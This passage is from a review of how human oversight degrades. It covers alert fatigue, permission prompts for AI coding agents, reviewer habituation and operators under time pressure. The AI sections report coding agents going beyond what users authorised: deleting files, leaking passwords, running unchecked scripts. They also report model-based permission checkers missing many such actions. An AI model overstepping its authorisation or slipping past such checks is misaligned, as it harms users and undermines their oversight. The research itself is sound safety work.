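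*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. Even correct overrides can therefore do harm by reinforcing the habit. In one example from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a prompt meant for people admitting a patient to hospital also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record, and the only sensible response was to override it.

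The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. Alert volume fell by 75% and acceptance improved. Having fewer alerts may have restored doctors' attention, but the remaining alerts were presumably also more relevant, so doctors had better reasons to accept them.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask for approval before they act. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as they work. A single programming task can produce dozens of requests.

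Users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Like the override rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully people review, because it depends on how many of the proposed actions are unacceptable. If only one in 100 were, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience.

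In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they checked an action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and the possible consequences. These accounts may not match what people do, since the paper also cites an eye-tracking study of code review in which people's behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

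Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour instead. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they followed 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each person had reviewed such code repeatedly.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

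The submissions did not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers had learned to trust the agents, were struggling with a growing backlog, or had become habituated. They favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their commenting most.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and all the main agents received updates during the study. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time, but for any one person the two increase together. The data show that people approved more and wrote less, but not how many bad changes they approved.

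### When agents damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports included confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of them.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, so nobody saw a prompt. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user enough to judge the action (some reports had both problems). Even a careful reader could have approved two of these prompts. One showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. The other showed a long line of code that made a one-word change to a file.

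These counts come from people who chose to report a problem, so they do not show how often review fails or prevents damage. But they suggest that inattentive clicking is only part of the trouble. Prompts can also be so frequent that people turn them off, and so uninformative that reading them does not help.

### An experiment on stating the consequences

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the information in a prompt matters. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice data and then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

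Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions and half were legitimate. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests refused, of 120 | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
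| C1 | C0 plus the exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| C2 | C1 plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| C3 | The same facts as C2, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, which reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% with C0 to 32.5% with C2. The comparison between C2 and C3 is more interesting because both present the same facts, but its result is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, C3 had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than C2, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Reviewers were about 5 seconds faster with C3 than with the log. C3 did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such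 requests with either interface.

These errors also have little to do with habituation. Twelve decisions were too few for anyone to tire of the prompt, and people using C0 took a median of 16 seconds per decision but still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Being more alert would not have given reviewers the facts they lacked.

The better interfaces had drawbacks. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and error rates stayed the same, reviewers who moved from C0 to C3 would stop about 3 more unsafe actions, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That is about 19 needless refusals for each unsafe action stopped. The change would still be worthwhile for the dosing tank, where an overdose is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, but not for an agent that renames holiday photos. The error rates would probably change, though.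 Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The experiment did not test where a prompt should appear on the screen. C3 put its statement of the combined effect directly above the decision buttons, and no group saw that statement anywhere else. But every reviewer had to answer the request in front of them, so the high error rate with C0 shows that a prominent position is not enough. The result supports reserving the space beside "continue" for the facts that bear on the decision. On the dosing screen, "Continue with next batch?" could become "Add 6 litres of chemical? The sensor reads low, but the pump total is already high."

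### When more review makes a system less safe

If people miss unsafe requests, a natural response is to send them more actions to check. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models why this could backfire. The model reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ reviews and then begins to tire. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

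With a capacity $C$ of 25, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review after the 25th until it reaches 20% at the 65th. If a dangerous action is equally likely to come anywhere among 125 requests, this reviewer has a 48% chance of catching it. If software instead selects the 25 riskiest requests for review, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer sees fewer dangerous actions but catches all of those, so the system stops 80% of all dangerous actions.

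Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, using a language model's risk scores to decide which ones went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part in this study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the main result follows directly from that assumption. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks, and two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, far more than a real reviewer is likely to see. The study is a good reason to measure how people tire, but its percentages should not guide staffing.

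Some human evidence supports the general idea. The review of clinical decision support cites research by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit. This is a correlation, and visits with many alerts may also involve busier clinicians or less useful alerts.

### Reducing the number of prompts

One way to ask users for confirmation less often is to make more actions safe. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes running Claude Code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Actions within those limits go ahead automatically, and the user hears only about attempts to exceed them. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

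If the sandbox removes only harmless requests, the remaining prompts also become more worth reading. If one of 100 prompts is unsafe, each has a 1% chance of being the unsafe one, and cutting the total to 16 raises that chance to about 6%. But Anthropic reports only the fall in prompts, not how many harmful actions users caught before and after. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted project files they had permission to change, and sandboxes so restrictive that users turned them off.

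A second model can take over some of the remaining decisions. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one to judge whether the user has authorised an action. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but not a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

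Automatic checkers have done worse in other tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside what the user had authorised. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checkers had little basis for enforcing them. They missed fewer violations when given an explicit scope and more context.

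That suggests asking people to set rules before the work begins. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access.

| How decisions were made | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
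|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. For each kind of action, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Cutting the number of prompts by about 40% did not make these people more careful. However, they spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole task, so there was little fatigue for the rules to prevent. Yan also recruited some people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

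### Varied prompts, undo and whole plans

Vance and colleagues' results support changing how a prompt looks. Moving the buttons would interrupt the practised press, but it would also cause slips, especially if "stop dosing" moved too. It is safer to keep the controls where they are and give the operator something new to read, such as the current batch's readings. Changing only the colour of a prompt with no new information may just get the operator to glance at it again.

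Undo relies less on anyone's judgement at the moment of approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

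Being able to undo changes would help in many real cases, since 40% of the damage in the reports with known outcomes was impossible to repair. But undoing a change cannot make a leaked password secret again, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations, so those actions still need a barrier beforehand. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users how reversible an action is, which would help them save their attention for the actions they cannot undo.

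A reviewer can also look at a whole plan or a finished batch of work instead of each step. Approving ten related changes together makes their combined effect easier to see, which the separate prompts in Hossain and colleagues' example concealed. However, some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although the agent may depart from it. A review at the end comes after any irreversible step, and the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study, who were judging completed pieces of work, still approved more and commented less as time went on. Checkpoints during the task are a compromise, and in an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

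*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends batch review along with other measures. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind. They would also take breaks, rotate between tasks, and gain nothing from approving. These proposals draw on research into automation and human-computer interaction, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them as a package. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. A question that appears before every approval could also become routine, as "are you sure?" did in Hawaii's missile-alert drills.

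Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This measures how many bad actions get through, which approval rates cannot do. It should also make reviewers more watchful, as one earlier failure did for the pilots in Wickens and colleagues' meta-analysis. Bainbridge objects that artificial failures undermine trust in the automation, but this objection is weaker where people already trust it too much. However, monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff instead of to decide when they need a break.

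Many developers and governments favour matching the amount of review to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. In the dosing tank, the controller could start a batch by itself when the sensor reading and the pump total agree, and show the prompt only when they do not. If this check were as accurate as the warning in the earlier example, which caught 99% of faults and sounded in 1% of normal batches, the operator would see about 55 prompts a year instead of 5,000. Roughly once in 20 years, the check would miss a fault and the batch would start without a prompt. If every batch needed confirmation, an operator who had stopped reading the prompts would approve all five faulty batches every year.

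## What time pressure changes

An operator who has half an hour to stop the dosing pump can open the wrong page, go back and try again. An operator who has ten seconds cannot. Time pressure is a state in which the time available for a task is close to, or less than, the time it requires. The ratio of the two gives a simple measure of it:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{required}}}{T_{\text{available}}}.$$

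When $R$ is 0.2, the operator has plenty of time to spare. As $R$ approaches 1, small delays start to matter, and above 1 the operator has to work faster, leave something out, or run out of time.

An operator's display affects how long a response takes, within a time limit usually set by the process. *Procedure and information displays in advanced nuclear control rooms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 42 students followed an emergency procedure on a simulated reactor, with 120 seconds for each attempt. One group read the procedure on one screen and the state of the plant on another. The other two groups saw the instructions on the plant diagram, near the relevant equipment. One of these groups saw them one action at a time, and the other saw them grouped by goal.

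| Display | Average time | $R$ | Attempts completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and plant on separate screens | 80 s | 0.67 | 88% | 4 |
| Combined, one action at a time | 56 s | 0.46 | 94% | 0 |
| Combined, actions grouped by goal | 49 s | 0.41 | 94% | 0 |

The same 120-second limit therefore put more pressure on people who had to look back and forth. Chen and colleagues did not vary the limit, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a shorter one. If people's average times followed a bell curve and nobody sped up, about 86% of people with the grouped display would finish within 60 seconds on average, compared with about 10% of those with separate screens. The combined displays also highlighted the relevant equipment and listed the completed steps, so closeness was not the only difference.

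Workload and stress often accompany time pressure but differ from it. Workload is the effort a task demands, which can be high without any deadline, as in long division without paper. Stress is a person's reaction to a demand or threat, and it can be severe even when the person has plenty of time. Hancock and Szalma (2003), in *Operator Stress and Display Design*, write that extreme stress first reduces and then defeats people's ability to take in information, which leaves them nothing to base a decision on. A frightened operator might miss a clear warning even with several minutes left to respond. A clock on the screen can also make people feel hurried without changing the time they have. *The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance* describes such clocks as a significant source of time pressure that researchers have largely neglected.

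Experimenters create time pressure either by telling people to hurry or by setting a time limit. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that some studies give everyone the same limit and others adjust it to each person's unhurried speed. A uniform limit puts more pressure on slower people, so the average effect can hide large differences between individuals.

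### Faster searches and fewer checks

People under time pressure work faster but less accurately. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied how this happens in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. After a glimpse of the whole image, they could see only the part visible through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the image they inspected.

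Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer time limit and 83.7% with the shorter one. Participants with the shorter limit moved the window faster and, when a bag contained no threat, inspected less of it before stopping. Their sensitivity, on a measure closely related to $d'$, was 1.96, compared with 2.81 under the longer limit, and they seemed to need more evidence before reporting a threat.

Some of that apparent caution may come from the scoring. The experiment counted a missing answer as "no threat", so a participant who ran out of time with a gun on the screen scored a miss without making a decision.

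An operator in a hurry might also end checks on the dosing tank too soon. Once the sensor reading looks normal, they might skip comparing it with the pump total because it feels like extra work. They might also skip checking the flow meter after pressing "stop dosing". The luggage experiment did not test such comparisons, so this is an inference from how soon people abandoned bags that seemed harmless.

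Rieger and colleagues also varied where the threats appeared. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn to look there first. Their averages imply the following detection rates.

| Time limit | Threat in the usual quarter | Threat elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About 94% | About 94% |
| 5 seconds | About 86% | About 81% |

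Placing the signal where people expected it made no difference to accuracy when they had ten seconds. When they had five, it prevented more than a third of the missed detections that time pressure would otherwise have caused. This fits the view that putting a signal where people already look matters more when they are short of time.

However, the evidence for this pattern is modest. The p-value was 0.021, and accuracy with ten seconds was so high that location could have improved it only a little. Participants also had dozens of trials to learn which quarter usually held the threat, and half of all bags contained one, whereas an operator who sees a real fault once a year has no such chance to learn.

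### How many looks fit into three seconds

The earlier formula for missing a signal allowed the operator 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds. Three seconds allow only six, so the chance of a miss becomes

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^6,$$

where $p$ is still the share of fixations that land on the signal. The chance is about 0.89 in a corner that gets 2% of fixations and 0.53 in a place that gets 10%. Good placement still helps, but the operator misses a well-placed signal more than half the time.

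Repeating the calculation for other deadlines shows when moving the signal helps most.

| Time available | Chance of a miss in the corner | Chance of a miss on the scan path | Misses prevented per 100 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.96 | 0.81 | 15 |
| 3 s | 0.89 | 0.53 | 35 |
| 7.5 s | 0.74 | 0.21 | 53 |
| 10 s | 0.67 | 0.12 | 55 |
| 30 s | 0.30 | 0.002 | 30 |
| 60 s | 0.09 | Below 0.001 | 9 |

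In this simple model, moving the signal prevents the most misses when the operator has about ten seconds. Operators with much less time miss most signals in either place, and those with much more find most of them in either place. The ten-second figure depends on the assumed two fixations a second and the assumed shares of 2% and 10%, but with any values the benefit would peak at some intermediate time.

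Improving an already good position also helps more when the deadline is short. Moving the signal from a place with 10% of fixations to one with 20% prevents 17 misses per 100 when the operator has 7.5 seconds, and 27 when they have three. But to notice 95 signals in 100 within three seconds, the operator would have to direct 39% of all fixations to the warning, which would make watching for it close to their main job. A sound, or a large moving signal like the chevrons that air traffic specialists never missed, avoids this problem because people can detect it while looking elsewhere.

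The operator also has to notice the warning early enough to diagnose the fault, decide what to do and press the control. Suppose those three steps together take 1.5 of the three seconds and each still succeeds 95 times in 100. The operator then has only three fixations in which to notice the warning. With the warning on the scan path, they would stop about 23 bad doses in 100, compared with about 68 under the earlier assumptions. Even 23 is optimistic, because nobody could diagnose a stuck sensor that fast.

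### Touchscreens, radar symbols and a reactor display

Few experiments vary both the interface and the time limit. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (Xue, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports one that did. Thirty students with some knowledge of aviation corrected flight readings that drifted out of range, brought back stray drones and selected enemy aircraft on a radar display. They used either a touchscreen or an ordinary screen with conventional input, with and without a time limit. The limit was 2 seconds when a light marked the problem and an arrow showed the remedy, 3 seconds with the light alone, and 4 seconds with neither.

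The time limit significantly raised the error rate, but the type of screen made no significant difference (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two screens are equally good, because the analysis had only one error rate for each of the 12 conditions. The detailed results do not clearly support the abstract's claim that touchscreens made people faster but less accurate under the tightest limit. With a time limit, responses averaged 2.16 seconds on the touchscreen and 2.10 seconds on the ordinary screen.

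The time limit changed the kind of error participants made more than the number. Undetected problems made up more than half of all errors under a time limit, whereas participants missed none without one. This follows partly from the design, since a problem with no time limit presumably stayed on the screen until someone saw it. The missed problems may still explain why the touchscreen mattered so little, because changing how people press a control does not help them if they have not seen the problem.

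Xue and colleagues also found that the time limit raised errors most, by 35%, in the tasks with the most guidance. They suggest that detailed prompts may do harm when people are in a hurry. But those tasks also had the shortest time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the guidance or the shorter limit was responsible.

Qu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Intuitive Design of Target Search Tasks*, compared three designs for radar symbols, keeping the symbols' number, position and information the same. Sixty people, 20 per design, saw a screen of symbols for 2, 4 or 6 seconds and then judged whether a sample symbol had been on it. The first design relied on physical resemblance, with brighter symbols for faster targets and larger symbols for lower ones. The second used common associations, such as red for a serious threat. The third used marks like those on existing radar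 screens.

After 6 seconds, accuracy was above 90% with every design, and the differences were not significant. After 2 seconds, accuracy depended heavily on the design. People using the resemblance design were right 98% of the time about speed, shown by brightness, and 73% about height, shown by size. They were right only 55% of the time about threat, shown by how much of the symbol was filled in, which is little better than guessing. The group whose symbols showed threat by colour judged it most accurately.

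These results suggest that people can read a poor symbol correctly when they have plenty of time but misread it when they are rushed. Qu and colleagues conclude that people need at least 4 seconds for a single task, but their data show that 2 seconds were enough for brightness and speed. The experiment tested memory for symbols, not the ability to act on them. Only the group with radar-style marks had radar training, so comparisons with that group can't separate the effects of training and design.

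The third interface, an ecological display for a nuclear reactor, comes closer to real supervisory control. Anokhin and Ivkin tested it on the full simulator of the Leningrad power station in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*. The operator had to control the water level in the drum-separators, large vessels that separate steam from water. If the level moves too far, the plant automatically cuts its power or shuts down. The display joined bars for water and steam flow with a line, much like the funnel in DURESS. It also forecast the level for the next three minutes and counted down the time until it reached a limit.

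Six licensed operators worked through four exercises and three scenarios, first with the conventional panels and then with the new display. The plant's automatic protection activated eight times with the conventional panels and twice with the new display. Most of the eight activations occurred in two scenarios where the automatic level controller failed and the operator had roughly a minute to respond.

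The result is promising, but practice and chance may each account for some of the improvement. The operators had already faced every fault once before they used the new display. If both displays were equally good and the 42 runs on each were independent, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 9% of the time. Every operator faced the same time limits with both displays, so the experiment cannot show whether the new display helps more when time is short.

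The new display differed from the old panels in placement as well as content. Operators using the old panels often walked between the control desk and instruments at the back of the room, while those using the new display stood at the desk and kept adjusting the controls. Anokhin and Ivkin worried that hurried operators would ignore the forecast. Adding cold water can make the level fall at first and then rise sharply, so an operator who reacts only to the present level may add far too much. Anokhin and Ivkin proposed another line on the display to show how far to adjust the flow at each step. That would save thinking time, but the operator would then be following advice as well as reading the state of the plant.

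### Following advice in a hurry

Rieger and Manzey (2020) note that people who use a decision aid often do worse than the aid would have done alone. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, participants fell furthest short of the best possible use of the aid when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

Time pressure can reduce this shortfall by making people rely on the aid more. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

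Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related result from Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice's own experiment suggests that this benefit is smaller when targets are easy to find, presumably because people can then find them without help even in a hurry.

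In the luggage experiment, participants with the shorter time limit did not rely more on the aid, which they had in half of the trials and which was right 85% of the time. The aid missed 1 threat in 30 but raised false alarms for 8 harmless bags in 30. Hurried participants missed about 15% of threats and raised false alarms for about 17% of harmless bags.

Rieger and colleagues think it was sensible that participants did not rely more on this aid, since people were more accurate without it. But on their measure of sensitivity, the aid scored 2.59, compared with 2.81 for unhurried participants and 1.96 for hurried ones, so the hurried group might have done better by following it. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier studies used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid.

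Following reliable advice in a hurry can improve an operator's overall accuracy while removing the protection the operator is there to provide. Suppose the dosing controller proposes to continue with 1,000 batches, one of which has a fault. An operator who always agrees is right 999 times but allows an overdose. An operator who catches the fault but needlessly refuses two good batches is right 998 times. If an overdose is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the first operator's errors do about 50 times as much harm as the second's.

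Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether showing people the reasons behind automated advice could offset the effects of time pressure. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More transparent advice made their decisions more accurate, and the shorter time made them less accurate, but transparency did not offset the harm done by time pressure. Designers should still provide the reasons, but cannot expect them to make up for the lost time.

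### Taking back control of a car

Some automated cars let the driver stop watching the road but require them to take over on request. The time budget is the time between the request and when the driver must be in control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

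An average driver with a 3-second time budget would have $R = 0.91$, which leaves almost no margin. With a 10-second budget, $R$ would be 0.27. A display that saved 0.3 seconds would lower these values to 0.81 and 0.24. That saving could prevent a crash with the shorter budget but go unnoticed with the longer one.

A car can display a takeover request on the dashboard or on a head-up display. In *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, new head-up displays led to faster responses on highways. They also increased the time to collision, which is the time the car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed. But they did not significantly improve drivers' awareness of the situation around them.

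Drivers who take over from an automated system have to redirect their attention, rebuild their picture of the traffic and decide what to do, as well as take the wheel. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* describes this sequence and notes that it is harder when drivers have less time. A driver who brakes within a second may still not know there is a lorry behind.

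*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compares head-up with lower displays and also examines time budgets, but in separate studies. It therefore cannot show whether the position of a request matters more when time is short. Answering that would require an experiment that tests both positions with both short and long time budgets.

### Time lost on the way to a control

A control room operator may have to find the right page on a display before using a control. In *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 operators from two nuclear sites about the causes of stress at work. Operators described important readings buried deep in menus and frequent switching between screens. The researchers coded 27 passages about interface problems, compared with 52 about complex tasks and 36 about emergencies and other sudden events.

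These counts show how often a subject came up, not how much delay it caused. The interview guide covered interface complexity on expert advice, so operators may have mentioned it more than they otherwise would. Wang and colleagues still identify a plausible way for an interface to use up time, because an operator searching through pages cannot be diagnosing the fault.

Suppose a fault in the dosing tank leaves the operator 12 seconds to stop the pump. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the warning, 5 to diagnose the fault and 1 to press a stop control beside the warning. The total is 10 seconds, so $R$, the time needed divided by the time available, is 0.83. If the control is three pages down and each page takes 2 seconds to find and open, the total rises to 16 seconds and $R$ to 1.33, so the operator stops the pump 4 seconds too late despite making no mistakes.

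Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, try to predict such times from the layout of a screen. Their model adds up the time for searching, deciding and moving the cursor:

$$T = k_v N(1+s) + a + b\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{50}+1\right) + k_c s + \alpha sN.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items on the screen, $s$ is the share of pairs of items with similar names, and $D$ is the cursor's travel distance in pixels. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to data from 548 successful actions in a simulated control room, where people checked readings against a written procedure. They fitted the constants separately for students and experienced operators and for three kinds of task. Xiao and colleagues call $1/N$ "target salience", but it measures how crowded the screen is, not how much the target stands out.

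The model's predictions for each step were off by an average of 3.17 seconds on held-out data. That is accurate enough to identify very slow steps, but it can be too coarse for comparing similar layouts. For example, the model predicts about 12 seconds for experienced operators on a typical hard task, with about 13 items and a cursor movement of 795 pixels. Halving the distance would save about 2.3 seconds, which is less than the average error.

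The breakdown of the time is harder to believe than the total. In the same example, the formula attributes about 10.5 of the 12 seconds to cursor movement. People do not need ten seconds to move a mouse across a screen, so this term must include something else, perhaps reading or checking. A designer who took it literally would shorten the cursor's path, even though the wording might be causing the delay. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out time pressure itself. It estimates the time required, but not how people change their behaviour when they have less time than that.

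Safety analysts have a cruder way to include such changes. The human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, multiplies the normal probability of an error by up to 11 when people lack time to detect and correct errors. The analyst judges what proportion $A$ of the full effect applies, and the multiplier becomes

$$(11-1)A + 1.$$

If half the effect of time shortage applies, the multiplier is 6 instead of the full 11, and an error probability of 0.01 rises to 0.06. Both the full multiplier and the proportion that applies are expert judgements, so the result is a rough estimate. It is the same whether a fast process or a slow menu caused the time shortage.

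### A confirmation with a time limit

None of these experiments varied both the position of a safety-critical confirmation and the time people had to answer it, and no published trial seems to have done so. The luggage experiment comes closest, but its participants searched for hidden objects instead of approving actions. Any advice about where to put a confirmation when time is short is therefore an inference.

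Operators should see a prompt sooner if it is on their scan path, but they may not read it. Habituation already encourages a quick "yes", and a deadline gives them another reason not to read. If "continue" is also the easiest button to reach, placing the prompt on the scan path might reduce unanswered prompts but increase mistaken approvals.

Reading additional information also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on AI agents, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the interface that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. With a 20-second limit, they would have run out of time on more than half of those decisions unless they sped up. A designer who expects short deadlines would have to cut the explanation to the one or two facts that most often change the reviewer's decision.

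The tighter the time limit, the more the outcome depends on what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. In Borst and colleagues' air traffic experiment, the computer carried out its advice if the participant did not respond within 30 seconds. The dosing controller instead leaves the pump off, so its prompt can safely wait. Where waiting is dangerous, the designer has to choose the less harmful default in advance, because under enough time pressure the default will often take effect.

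A useful trial would show operators a prompt either beside their current work or in a corner of the display, keeping its wording, size and colour the same. It would give them either ample or barely enough time to answer, and include some requests they should refuse. The researchers should count mistaken approvals and unanswered prompts separately, because a single error rate could hide the fact that a layout reduces one and increases the other.

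### Deadlines that no layout can meet

A better layout can turn a late response into a timely one only if

$$T_{\text{best layout}} < T_{\text{available}} < T_{\text{present layout}}.$$

In the 12-second example, the operator needed 10 seconds to respond with the stop control beside the warning and 16 with it three pages down. Moving the control beside the warning lets the operator respond in time if the fault allows between 10 and 16 seconds. With more time, the operator succeeds either way, though the shorter path leaves more margin for mistakes. With less than 10 seconds, the operator fails either way unless the designer can also reduce the time needed to notice or diagnose the fault.

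Operators differ in how quickly they respond, so these boundaries are blurred. Designers should compare the deadline with the time that slow operators need, not the average. In studies of drivers taking over from an automated car, the longest average time in any one study was almost 20 seconds, about seven times the overall average. A deadline that gives the typical operator enough time could be too short for someone absorbed in another task, and automation makes that more likely by freeing people to do other things.

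If operators can't respond in time even with the best layout, the designer has to slow the process down or make the shut-off automatic. With an automatic shut-off, the purpose of the operator's display changes to showing whether the shut-off has worked and what still needs doing.
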